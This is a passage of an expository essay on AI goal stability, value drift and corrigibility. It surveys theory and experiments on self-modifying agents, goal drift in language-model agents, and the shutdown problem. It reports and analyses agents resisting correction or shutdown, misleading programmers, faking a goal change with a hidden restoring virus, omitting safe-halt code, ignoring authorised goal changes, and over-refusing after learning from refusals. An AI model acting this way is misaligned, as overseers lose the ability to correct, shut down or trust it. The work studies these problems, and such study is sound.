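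Other imperfections don't grow this way. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε in each period. It can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 if ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.9, and this limit is the same whether or not it can modify itself. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs or too steep a discount. Such an agent never chooses a successor that looks worse by its own standards, which are nearly right, whereas an agent that optimises carelessly might. These are worst cases, though, and the analysis leaves out any people who might notice the decline and correct it.

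Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study learners that can increase their own *capacity*, roughly the variety of patterns they can fit. A learner with too much capacity can fit any past data perfectly and still predict new data poorly. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent is guaranteed to stay able to learn from a limited sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if its capacity has a fixed limit. Without one, changes that score well under its current utility function can make a learnable task unlearnable. They propose that an agent accept a change only if it improves performance on validation data and keeps capacity below a set cap.

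The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats all such formal results as conditional on their assumptions. It warns that a constraint engineers have verified for one version of a system may fail after the system revises itself. If a system revises both its skills and the evaluator that grades them, engineers can lose a fixed standard for comparison, like von Weizsäcker's economist, whose measuring rod changes length. The survey therefore calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision, and for engineers to distinguish authorised changes of goal from unauthorised drift. Theorem 16 can't make that distinction, because it measures loss by the original utility function, regardless of who approved the change.

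### When the goal recommends a different goal

Miller and colleagues list the exceptions that Omohundro allowed. A system might have a preference about the form of its own utility function, or storing the function might take too many resources. Miller and colleagues are most interested in the exception that arises when other agents can see the function and respond to it. Omohundro's example is a system that adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, to deter attacks.

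Miller and colleagues also consider promises. Suppose an AI system gains 10 units of utility if Alice is nice to it, and it promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 3. Once she has been nice, it would do better to break the promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the system gets nothing. If it visibly changes its utility function so that breaking the promise would lower its utility by more than 3, Alice can trust it, and it gains 7 overall, as measured by its old function. A machine with this ability could also collect the million dollars in Kavka's puzzle by giving itself a desire to drink the toxin.

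An agent can gain a similar advantage in bargaining by changing its own goals. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one has made itself find anything below $80 unbearable, a partner who can see this will probably give it $80. But if both have changed themselves in this way, they both get nothing.

Even a commitment to honesty can leave a machine worse off. For example, a machine might be defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if they can't tell which it is. A machine that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so if it says nothing, the attackers know the castle is weak. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 8 to the machine, an honest machine gets 5 on average, while a known liar always gets 8.

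These cases don't contradict Theorem 16. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself, and Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program, whereas Alice's behaviour depends on the agent's program and how the agent has modified it. Miller and colleagues accept the logic of the theorem, since their agent also changes its function only when the change scores higher under its present function. Judging changes this way usually leads an agent to keep its goals, but it can lead the agent to give up a goal when others can see it.

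*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for this kind of incentive. The test takes the value, by the agent's current goal, of a state in which that goal has changed, and caps it at what the same state would be worth if the goal had stayed the same. If the cap alters which actions are best, the current goal encourages what the paper calls *goal tampering*. In the bargaining example, changing the goal is worth $80. If the unchanged agent would get $50, the cap lowers that $80 to $50, and the agent no longer has a reason to change.

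An agent would often do better still if it could fake the change. Miller and colleagues imagine one that really adopts a new utility function, but first hides a virus near its code that will later restore the old one. The new agent doesn't want the old goal back, so it uses resources to search for any such virus. It protects the new goal for the same reason it would once have protected the old one. Its partners also know about the danger, so the change earns less trust than it otherwise would.

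Competition could push the process much further. Suppose many AI systems are struggling to survive, and each can gain resources by giving a little more weight to whatever makes it a better ally or a more frightening enemy. Any system that refuses falls behind and dies. Miller and colleagues argue that the survivors would end up with nearly the same utility function and hardly any trace of their original goals, unless they could agree to limit the competition. This argument is speculative and assumes that even a slight disadvantage is fatal. A single system much more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change.

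An agent can also lose its original goal completely even though it approves every change. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and to make it binding, each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. Suppose this raises the expected output from 40 of each to 60 of each. Then a third machine unexpectedly appears, whose utility function rewards thumbtacks and penalises paperclips, and it threatens war unless the other two adopt its values. War would leave 20 of each product, while giving in would mean 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared function, war is worth 20 and giving in is worth 50, so they give in, and the former paperclip maximiser now aims for a world without paperclips.

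Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent should have attached a condition to the first change, forbidding any later change that would be a loss under its original utility function. If it does the same every time, it will change its goals only when the change is not a loss under any of its past utility functions. This is the unanimity criterion, applied to the goals the agent has actually had. The condition would have preserved some paperclips, but it would have meant a war that was much worse than surrender under the shared function. A one-sided condition would serve the original goal even better, by protecting paperclips but letting the agent stop caring about thumbtacks whenever that became convenient. But a thumbtack maximiser that could read this condition would have little reason to join the alliance.

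## Gandhi's pills: many small changes, each acceptable when made

The paperclip maximiser that joined an alliance lost its goal partly because nobody expected the third machine. An agent can also lose its values without such bad luck, through a series of changes so slight that it has a good reason to accept each one.

The usual illustration of how values can drift through small changes began as an argument that they would stay stable. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) imagine offering Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he will probably refuse. They conclude that most utility functions should be stable in the same way, as long as the agent can correctly predict the effects of changing itself.

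Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) changes the offer. Gandhi will get $1 million for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and could give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again. At the start, he might be willing to go down to 95% of his original reluctance and no further, but by the time he decides about the sixth pill he is already at 95% and minds murder a little less. If at each stage he is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

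### Ten offers

Suppose Gandhi will receive ten offers. Each pays him 1 to take a pill that shifts his values by one unit, so after *n* pills he is at position *n*. At position *n*, he counts the loss from ending up at position *m* as 0.6(*m* − *n*)². We assume a payment is worth 1 to him at every position, which puts his judgments from different positions on a common scale.

At any position, Gandhi values taking one more pill and then stopping at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and taking two more at 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. A naive Gandhi therefore takes the first pill and expects to refuse the second, because taking it would be a mistake by his present values. But at position 1 the second pill is worth 0.4 to him, again assuming he then stops. He takes all ten, expecting to gain 0.4 each time.

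| Rated from | No pills | One pill | Ten pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −50 |
| Position 5 | −15 | −8.6 | −5 |
| Position 10 | −60 | −47.6 | 10 |

The slide is bad under initial evaluation and good under final evaluation. Unanimity doesn't rank ten pills against none, because the Gandhis disagree. If all eleven voted, the six at positions 5 to 10 would outvote the five before them in favor of ten pills.

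The problem arises because the loss grows with the square of the distance. If the loss were 0.6 per unit, Gandhi at position 0 would rate all ten pills at 10 − 6 = 4, a net gain by his own values. Because the loss is squared, someone who wanted to corrupt him would have to pay more than 60 to move him ten units at once, but only a little more than 6 in total to do it in ten steps. With a hundred steps of a tenth of a unit each, the total would be little more than 0.6. Smaller steps make each Gandhi object less to the next one, but the first Gandhi's loss from the whole series is still 60.

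A sophisticated Gandhi reasons backwards from the last offer. He knows he will accept the tenth pill however far his values have moved by then, because no other offers will follow it. At the ninth offer, he therefore expects to move one unit anyway. Accepting the ninth pill as well would move him two units, which is worth −0.4 instead of 0.4, so he refuses. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer. He refuses nine pills, accepts the last and ends up with 0.4, the best result available by his original values.

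This depends on the rules for the offers. If there were ten possible offers and one refusal ended them, he would accept the tenth pill, so he would refuse the ninth, so he would accept the eighth, and so on back to the first, which he would refuse. He would get nothing, although a single pill would have been worth 0.4. With nine possible offers, he would accept the first and refuse the second. If he doesn't know which offer will be the last, he can't reason backward from it.

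### Progress, by one definition

The slide is also an improvement sequence in von Weizsäcker's sense, since at every position Gandhi prefers the next one. His preferences are also adaptive, because taking a pill strengthens his preference for having taken it. If he went back, he would lose the payment of 1 and a further 0.6.

The smoker in the earlier example passed the test up to this point, but a few cigarettes satisfied her less once she was used to them, whereas Gandhi gets more satisfaction from each position once he is used to it. On the common scale, his satisfaction rises from 0 to 0.4 when he takes the first pill and to 1 when he has adjusted to it, then to 1.4, 2 and eventually 10. So the usual complaint about cigarettes, that the habit leaves the smoker worse off by her own later standards, doesn't apply to him.

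The Improvement Axiom implies that Gandhi should prefer this whole sequence to staying as he is. He doesn't, because he rates the sequence at −50. Von Weizsäcker considers the axiom a rather weak assumption. It is plausible for food and cities, where a person mostly cares about her own satisfaction. But Gandhi cares about the people he might kill, and knowing that he will feel content about killing them does not reassure him.

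### Where to stop

Alexander's remedy is a *Schelling fence*, named after Thomas Schelling, which is a more or less arbitrary line that a person treats as special because it is the only one he can expect himself to hold. Gandhi might swear an oath to take only five pills, but once he has taken them, he will be eager to swear a new oath at 90%.

The fence works only if Gandhi believes that crossing it would lead him to take all the pills, much as Ainslie's planner treats today's choice as a test case. In the ten-offer model, the best place for the fence is after one pill. Suppose Gandhi at position 1 believes that if he takes a second pill he will take them all. The second pill is then worth 9 − 0.6 × 81 = −39.6 to him, and he refuses. If he believes that he can put up another fence at position 2, the second pill is worth 0.4 and he takes it. Some fences are easier to hold than others. In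 Alexander's example of someone who wants to stop playing a computer game and go to bed, midnight is a better fence than 12:10 because it is hard to explain why he should stop at 12:10 instead of 12:20.

A commitment doesn't require this belief. Alexander suggests that Gandhi give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth pill. In the model, a penalty slightly above 0.4 is enough to stop a Gandhi who thinks he is taking only one more. But the penalty works only if he still cares about the possessions, and a pill that changes his values might change that too.

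The friend could instead judge each pill for himself, but he would need to compare Gandhi with the man he was before the first pill. If the friend approves any one-unit change from the previous Gandhi, he will approve all ten pills, but if he allows a total change of at most two units, he will refuse the third. He also mustn't take the pills himself, or admire Gandhi so much that his own values change too.

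All these remedies can also block moral growth. Suppose the ten positions lead from accepting slavery to opposing it, and the man gains something from each step, such as a neighbour's respect. The numbers can be the same as before, with the slaveholder at position 0 rating the whole change at −50 and the abolitionist at position 10 rating it at 10. A fence after the first step would have kept him a slaveholder. Yudkowsky and colleagues remark that an AI system built in 1800 with the values of the time might now be fighting to bring slavery back. They call fixed moral values undesirable, but think most random changes would be worse.

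They suggest fixing how values may change and leaving the values themselves open. An AI system might do what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does and could consider many more moral arguments. This would exclude the pills, which give Gandhi no argument for murder. But reflection also proceeds in steps, and Stuart Armstrong objected in *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013) that a series of small revisions, each of which the reasoner endorses, could lead to values he would originally have found appalling. A limit on how far values may move from where they started would prevent this, but it would also stop some reasoners who were right to go further.

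Fences are also unnecessary when, unlike with Gandhi's pills, accepting one small change doesn't make the next easier to accept. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban other opinions.

### Drift that nobody chooses

Gandhi knows that he is taking pills. A radical student who becomes a cautious official may never have faced a choice between the two sets of values, and a fault can change a program's goals without anyone intending it. A realistic agent wants to protect its goal, but it can do so only if it notices the change. The LessWrong wiki's entry *preference stability* adds that a less advanced agent might want to keep its preferences but not understand which changes to itself would preserve them.

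Even a very reliable agent can corrupt its goals if it changes itself enough times. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect that a self-improving AI may have to make a million consecutive changes to its code without a catastrophe. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63%.

Checking each step may not help either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that develops over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly in any one of them. It cites simulations by Lam and colleagues, who modelled drift as a random process and found that behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey gives that figure only as an order of magnitude.

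Random changes partly cancel out. After 1,000 steps of 0.1 units in random directions along a line, an agent is typically about 3 units from where it started. If something in its environment pushes every step the same way, it ends up 100 units away. A monitor that reacts only to steps larger than 0.5 units would miss both kinds of drift, and an oath to refuse pills doesn't help an agent that doesn't know it is taking them. To catch either kind, someone has to keep a record of the agent's original values and compare the agent with it from time to time.

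### Do people see it coming?

A naive Gandhi goes wrong by expecting his later self to share his present values. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson looked for this mistake in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), using studies with more than 19,000 adults. They asked some people how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much these would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. In another study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but only $80 to see a concert now by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

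These were different people, and memory may exaggerate change. Quoidbach and his co-authors partly answered the worry about memory with a separate survey that had measured the personalities of the same adults about ten years apart. Those adults had changed roughly as much as the people in the new study remembered changing. The study had no such check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection. The researchers asked people to predict their future personalities, then calculated the predicted change from their answers. Suppose a woman is sure she will move one point on a personality scale but has no idea in which direction. Her best prediction is her present score, which the method counts as predicting no change. Ten years later she will report, correctly, that she moved a point. The concert tickets are better evidence, because someone who expects her taste to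 change should pay less to see a band she likes now, even if she doesn't know how her taste will change.

Economists have a related idea called *projection bias*. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), suppose that people see which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. A person's prediction of her later utility is then

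(1 − α) × (her actual later utility) + α × (her utility with present tastes),

where α is 0 if she predicts perfectly and 1 if she expects no change at all. They cite an experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let office workers choose a snack for the following week. Among those who would get it at a hungry time of day, 78% chose something unhealthy if they were hungry when they chose, but only 56% did if they had just eaten.

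In the ten-offer model, a moderate bias is enough to start the slide. The second pill will be worth 0.4 to Gandhi at position 1, but by his values at position 0 it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. If he misses a fraction α of the change in his values, he predicts that the pill will be worth 0.4 − 1.2α to his next self. This is negative whenever α is more than a third, so he feels sure that he will stop after one pill.

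This matters in practice to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, because many plan to give most of their money decades from now. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), Joey Savoie reviewed 38 people he had known as committed members in 2013 and judged that roughly half had drifted away within five years. Peter Hurford later analyzed the movement's own survey and found higher retention, with about 60% still involved after four or five years.

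Both figures are rough. Savoie's sample was small and informal, and people who leave a movement seldom answer its surveys. Some people also leave because they are exhausted or have young children, though they care about the poor as much as before. Neither study measured beforehand whether members expected to stay, so the figures are better evidence that commitments fade than that people fail to foresee it.

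### Measuring drift in AI systems

Researchers can run the pill experiment more directly on language models. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models from 2024 and 2025 could rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations it devised, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In some of the 54 runs the model had no assigned goal, and in others its goal was to make itself better or happier.

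Whether the changes stopped depended mostly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in every run, usually after a few versions, and discarded about 70% of their drafts. GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine and discarded fewer than 4% of its drafts. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped.

He then tested a sample of the changes made in the "better" runs. The same model, working under the older prompt, compared answers produced under the old and new prompts without knowing which was which, much as Gandhi at position *n* would judge position *n* + 1. For GPT-4o, all twenty comparisons were too close to call. For GPT-5.1, the older version won eight and the newer three, with seven undecided, so many of its changes were not improvements by the standard it held when it made them. The audit compared only neighbouring versions, so GPT-4o's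 last version could still behave differently from its first, just as Gandhi could find each of ten pills acceptable and no longer be a pacifist after the tenth.

The wording of the prompts changed a lot in some runs. When told to make itself happier, GPT-4o began with a prompt about being an AI without human emotions. By the tenth version it had dropped every reference to being an AI, and it ended with "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". But honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power as a value. This is reassuring about what the models wrote, but Stroganov didn't test whether their behavior was as stable.

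Other experiments measure how models behave over long use. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a single goal, such as maximising profit, then sent them news and emails that favoured another, such as cutting emissions. All four models drifted to some extent, though the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) in the hardest setting.

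*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and nearly all of them held to the goal for thirty rounds. But several lost it when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, and could read the record of its actions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. A model that would have refused the first pill can still start from position 5 if it treats its predecessor's record as a guide.

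The starting point also matters in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), in which models played people with value profiles drawn from an international survey. Between 1.9% and 6.4% of these characters drifted on the stricter measure, depending on the model. But that measure starts from each character's first two conversations, so it misses any departure from the assigned profile that had already happened by then. Many characters with moderate values ended up more traditional and more concerned with security than their profiles specified.

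Training changes the model itself, sometimes quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during training and asked each copy questions about topics such as immigration. Most of the change came when the models learned to imitate example answers. In one Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and nearly peaked within the first tenth of that stage. The examples came from conversations with an older chatbot that tended to give neutral answers, so the model probably learned its neutrality from them. Later training on people's preferences between answers had much less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values.

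Agents that go on learning after release are closer to Gandhi's situation. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed such agents for up to 800 steps and found that they became less safe even when they learned only from harmless tasks. Adding examples of refusals to their experience made them safer but also made them refuse too much. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that agents moved from the behavior people wanted to self-serving behavior, either because they discovered that it was rewarded or because they copied other agents.

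Measuring drift requires specifying which goal the agent should have kept. In another of their tests, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for fifteen rounds, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it answered without extended reasoning. Neither drifted from its original goal, even though the person entitled to change that goal had done so.

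## An agent that can be switched off or corrected

Qwen3-235B probably had no motive for pursuing profit after its instructions changed. But an agent has a motive to refuse a new goal if it rates the future by its present utility function and foresees how a new function would change its behaviour. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe an agent that maximises a function U and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. The agent still rates the future by U, so learning this doesn't make it want U*. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change and to mislead its programmers about what it is maximising.

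In the three-period example, suppose the programmers plan to replace values A with values B after the first period. The agent rates the outcome at 3 if it lets them (Change) and at 15 if it keeps values A (Stay). It would therefore give up any amount of value below 12 to avoid the correction.

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. They set four conditions:

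- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to mislead its programmers. They reject adding a penalty to the utility function for each kind of bad behaviour, because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers and so would look for ways of doing it that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by putting a cooler inside it to counteract the heat.

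To study the problem on a small scale, they consider an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility function should make it shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause a press. Any systems it builds should also obey the button, and the agent should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

### Correction under other evaluators

The agent resists because it uses initial evaluation. Under final evaluation it would accept the correction, because Change scores 24 by values B and Stay scores 15 by values A. Accepting also scores higher under real-time evaluation, by 17 to 15. But an agent that used either of these methods would accept the same retraining from a thief just as readily, and it would resist a correction towards values that are harder to satisfy. If we halve the B numbers, refusing scores higher under both methods, even though the programmers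 are asking for exactly the same change.

Unanimity doesn't rank the two courses, so the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If doing nothing means keeping the present values, the self with values A can veto the correction. If it means leaving the programmers alone, resisting them needs everyone's consent, and the self with values B would object. A designer could make an agent tolerate correction by choosing the second definition. But the agent would have no reason to help the programmers or fix a broken button, because the self with values A would object to that.

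An agent that judges by an outside standard should accept a correction if it is an improvement and refuse it otherwise. This would be ideal if the agent could apply the standard reliably. But an AI system built in 1800 and convinced that slavery was right would refuse correction as confidently as a system whose values really were right, and people most need to correct an agent when it is wrong about such things. Most researchers have instead kept initial evaluation and looked for other ways to remove the agent's incentive to resist correction.

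### Compensation for being switched off

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI system rigged with explosives that someone is ready to detonate at the first sign of disloyalty. A very capable system would try to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposes making the system indifferent to whether the explosives go off, and Soares and colleagues apply a version of this idea to the shutdown button.

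Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. If the agent knows someone is about to press the shutdown button, it will give up anything worth less than 6 to stop them. If the programmers raise the value of shutting down to 15, the agent will prefer to be shut down and might do harm to provoke someone into pressing the button. The programmers need to add exactly 6 to the original 4, so that both outcomes are worth 10.

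The right amount changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent finds a way to make carrying on worth 13, the compensation has to rise to 9. Soares and colleagues therefore define the compensation separately for each action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[U<sub>N</sub> given no press and *a*] − E[U<sub>S</sub> given a press and *a*].

Here E is the expected value, U<sub>N</sub> is the agent's ordinary utility function and U<sub>S</sub> is one that rewards shutting down. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can no longer affect *f*, so it does best by shutting down. Before that, it expects the same utility from action *a* whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press.

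Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up any value to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine that it writes the software for some building machinery. Suppose it can save time by leaving out the code that brings the machines to a safe halt. Carrying on would then be worth 11 instead of 10, but a shutdown would be a disaster, worth −50 instead of 4. The compensation for a shutdown rises from 6 to 61, so the agent expects 11 whether or not the button is pressed. It would expect only 10 if it included the code, so it leaves the code out.

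The condition "given no press" causes a different fault. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that will press the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 given no press. It acts as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this. They are less hopeful about the machinery, because the agent is indifferent only if the compensation covers whatever it loses by shutting down.

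The smoking licence also uses compensation to make a restriction acceptable, but the government fixes the smoker's refund in advance, so she can't increase it by her own behaviour. The agent's compensation covers any damage it does to its own shutdown, so it loses nothing by causing that damage. If the programmers fixed the compensation at 6, the agent would care about the machinery again, because a bad shutdown would be worth −44 and a safe one 10. But it would also resist a press whenever its prospects rose above 10. The smoker has a further reason to cooperate, because her earlier self wants the restraint and pays for it, whereas only the programmers want the agent restrained.

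Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* says the method should make an agent want to preserve the switch, but the formula doesn't achieve this. Koen Holtman later designed agents that meet all five requirements for a shutdown button, and a sixth that he added. But *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which presents his designs, also describes a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than people would like, so the list of requirements may be incomplete.

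### The switch as a source of information

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell look for a reason an agent might want its off switch to work. They model a robot that wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12 to a human. Acting without consulting her is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows the action's value and never makes a mistake, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 5 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, because it learns what she wants from her decision.

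If she decides wrongly with probability *p*, waiting is worth

½ × 10(1 − *p*) − ½ × 12*p* = 5 − 11*p*.

The robot will wait as long as *p* is below 5/11, or about 45%. If she is less reliable than that, it will switch itself off.

A robot also has less reason to let people decide as it becomes surer of what they want. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 7.8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10.2*p*, so it will wait only if she makes fewer than about 12 mistakes in 100 decisions. If it is 99% sure, the limit falls to about 1.2 in 100.

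*The Off-Switch Game* also notes that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to do without the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes this condition and a related finding by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a robot can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on her underlying preferences than by obeying her literally. The robot could use her past choices to estimate how reliable she is, as in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). Andrew Garber and colleagues studied a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. They found that giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait for her decision.

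Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in 2018. The robot defers because of its beliefs, and its programmers may have given it the wrong ones. Suppose the action is equally likely to be good or bad, and the human makes mistakes 5% of the time. Because of a programming error, the robot is 90% sure that the action is good and expects her to be wrong 20% of the time. If she tries to switch it off, it calculates that the action still has a 69% chance of being good and that carrying on is worth about 3.2, so it treats her command as a mistake. Carrying on is actually worth about −10.9. The switch fails because of a programming error, which is one of the problems it is meant to deal with.

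Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and they assume they can correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Although it is uncertain about the facts, it has no uncertainty about the rule its programmers gave it for interpreting them.

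### An agent that ignores its own inconsistency

In a 2021 paper on reward tampering, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna analyze correction in terms of time inconsistency. They consider agents that judge the future by their current reward function, even though someone may change that function later. The change would make such an agent time-inconsistent, because its later choices would follow a different function. Some of these agents take this inconsistency into account when they plan, and others ignore it.

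Suppose an agent's current reward function rates tomorrow's work at 10 if the agent keeps its goal and at 2 if its programmers correct it. An agent that takes its inconsistency into account will give up any amount of reward below 8 to prevent the correction, just as a sophisticated planner binds himself in advance. An agent that ignores its inconsistency assumes that tomorrow it will carry out today's plan whatever its reward function is. It expects 10 in both cases, so it has no reason to prevent the correction or to cause it.

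The ignorant agent makes this same mistake. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues treated ignorance as a design fault that could lead an agent to damage itself, but ignorance also makes an agent easier to correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) mentions a cruder form of ignorance, in which the agent can't learn that people might shut it down. An agent of the 2021 kind may know about this possibility and still leave it out of its plans.

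The same distinction matters for programs that learn from rewards. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal side of interrupting AI systems, describes Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's finding that repeated interruptions can teach a program to avoid or seek them. They also showed that some learning methods, such as Q-learning, don't have this problem. Q-learning rates an action as if the best available choices will follow it, so an interruption doesn't lower the action's rating.

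But an agent that ignores its inconsistency may plan badly. Suppose the agent has to close a bridge today so that it can repair the bridge tomorrow, but its programmers intend to give it a different job overnight. It closes the bridge anyway, because it plans as if it will finish the repair. An agent with Armstrong's compensation would do the same. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press the button. Neither agent has any reason to keep its button working.

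### Three theorems about the button

Thornley (2024) shows in *The shutdown problem* that these difficulties affect more than a few designs. His theorems don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In the first theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press.

A sensible planner would meet most of the First Theorem's conditions. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available, it prefers a better chance of a better outcome, and it thinks at least one step ahead. It also has no objection to interfering with the button in itself. Thornley proves that such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to carry on, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers to shut down.

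His Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference one way or the other. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its life may be short or long, and in either case it may discover from 0 to 5 facts. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If its preferences are *complete*, it can compare any two lives, either preferring one or ranking them equally. But it can rank each short life equal to at most one of the six long lives, because it ranks no two long lives equally. So of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, it ranks at most 6 equally and has a preference in at least 30.

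According to the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control whether it shuts down. A useful agent should be willing to forgo 50 facts now to discover 101 in the next period. Thornley shows that if such an agent is indifferent to an extra period without discoveries, it will also forgo the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101.

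Trainers could try to make the agent dislike interfering with the button, which would violate a condition of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts that this is enough. The trainers couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or only to avoid the particular acts they had penalised. And a large enough gain might outweigh even a general aversion.

Another response is to make the agent want to shut down. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) that if such a system escaped human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming people. Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) also proposes an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into switching it off, which Goldstein and Robinson consider a less serious problem. Thornley adds that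 the agent is unlikely to be very useful.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the First Theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request might change an agent's mind both because it is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous and because an agent that cares what people want would rather not disobey them. Thorstad adds that an agent could fall well short of perfect obedience and still stop when people warned it of a catastrophe.

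Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't rule out agents like the dog. But an agent that treats a request as evidence is in the same position as the robot in the off-switch game, and Carey's objection applies to it. An agent that cares about people's wishes would be safer, but Thornley worries that trainers can't confirm they have produced one.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines an agent as *preferring* one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If they valued pistachio and plain mint equally, the small improvement of adding chips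 would make them always choose the mint over pistachio. Their preferences are incomplete because they have no preference between pistachio and plain mint but don't value them equally either.

Thornley proposes to train agents with gaps that no improvement could close. They would have preferences only between lives of the same length, a condition called POST (for "preferences only between same-length trajectories"). Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. Resisting costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life more likely:

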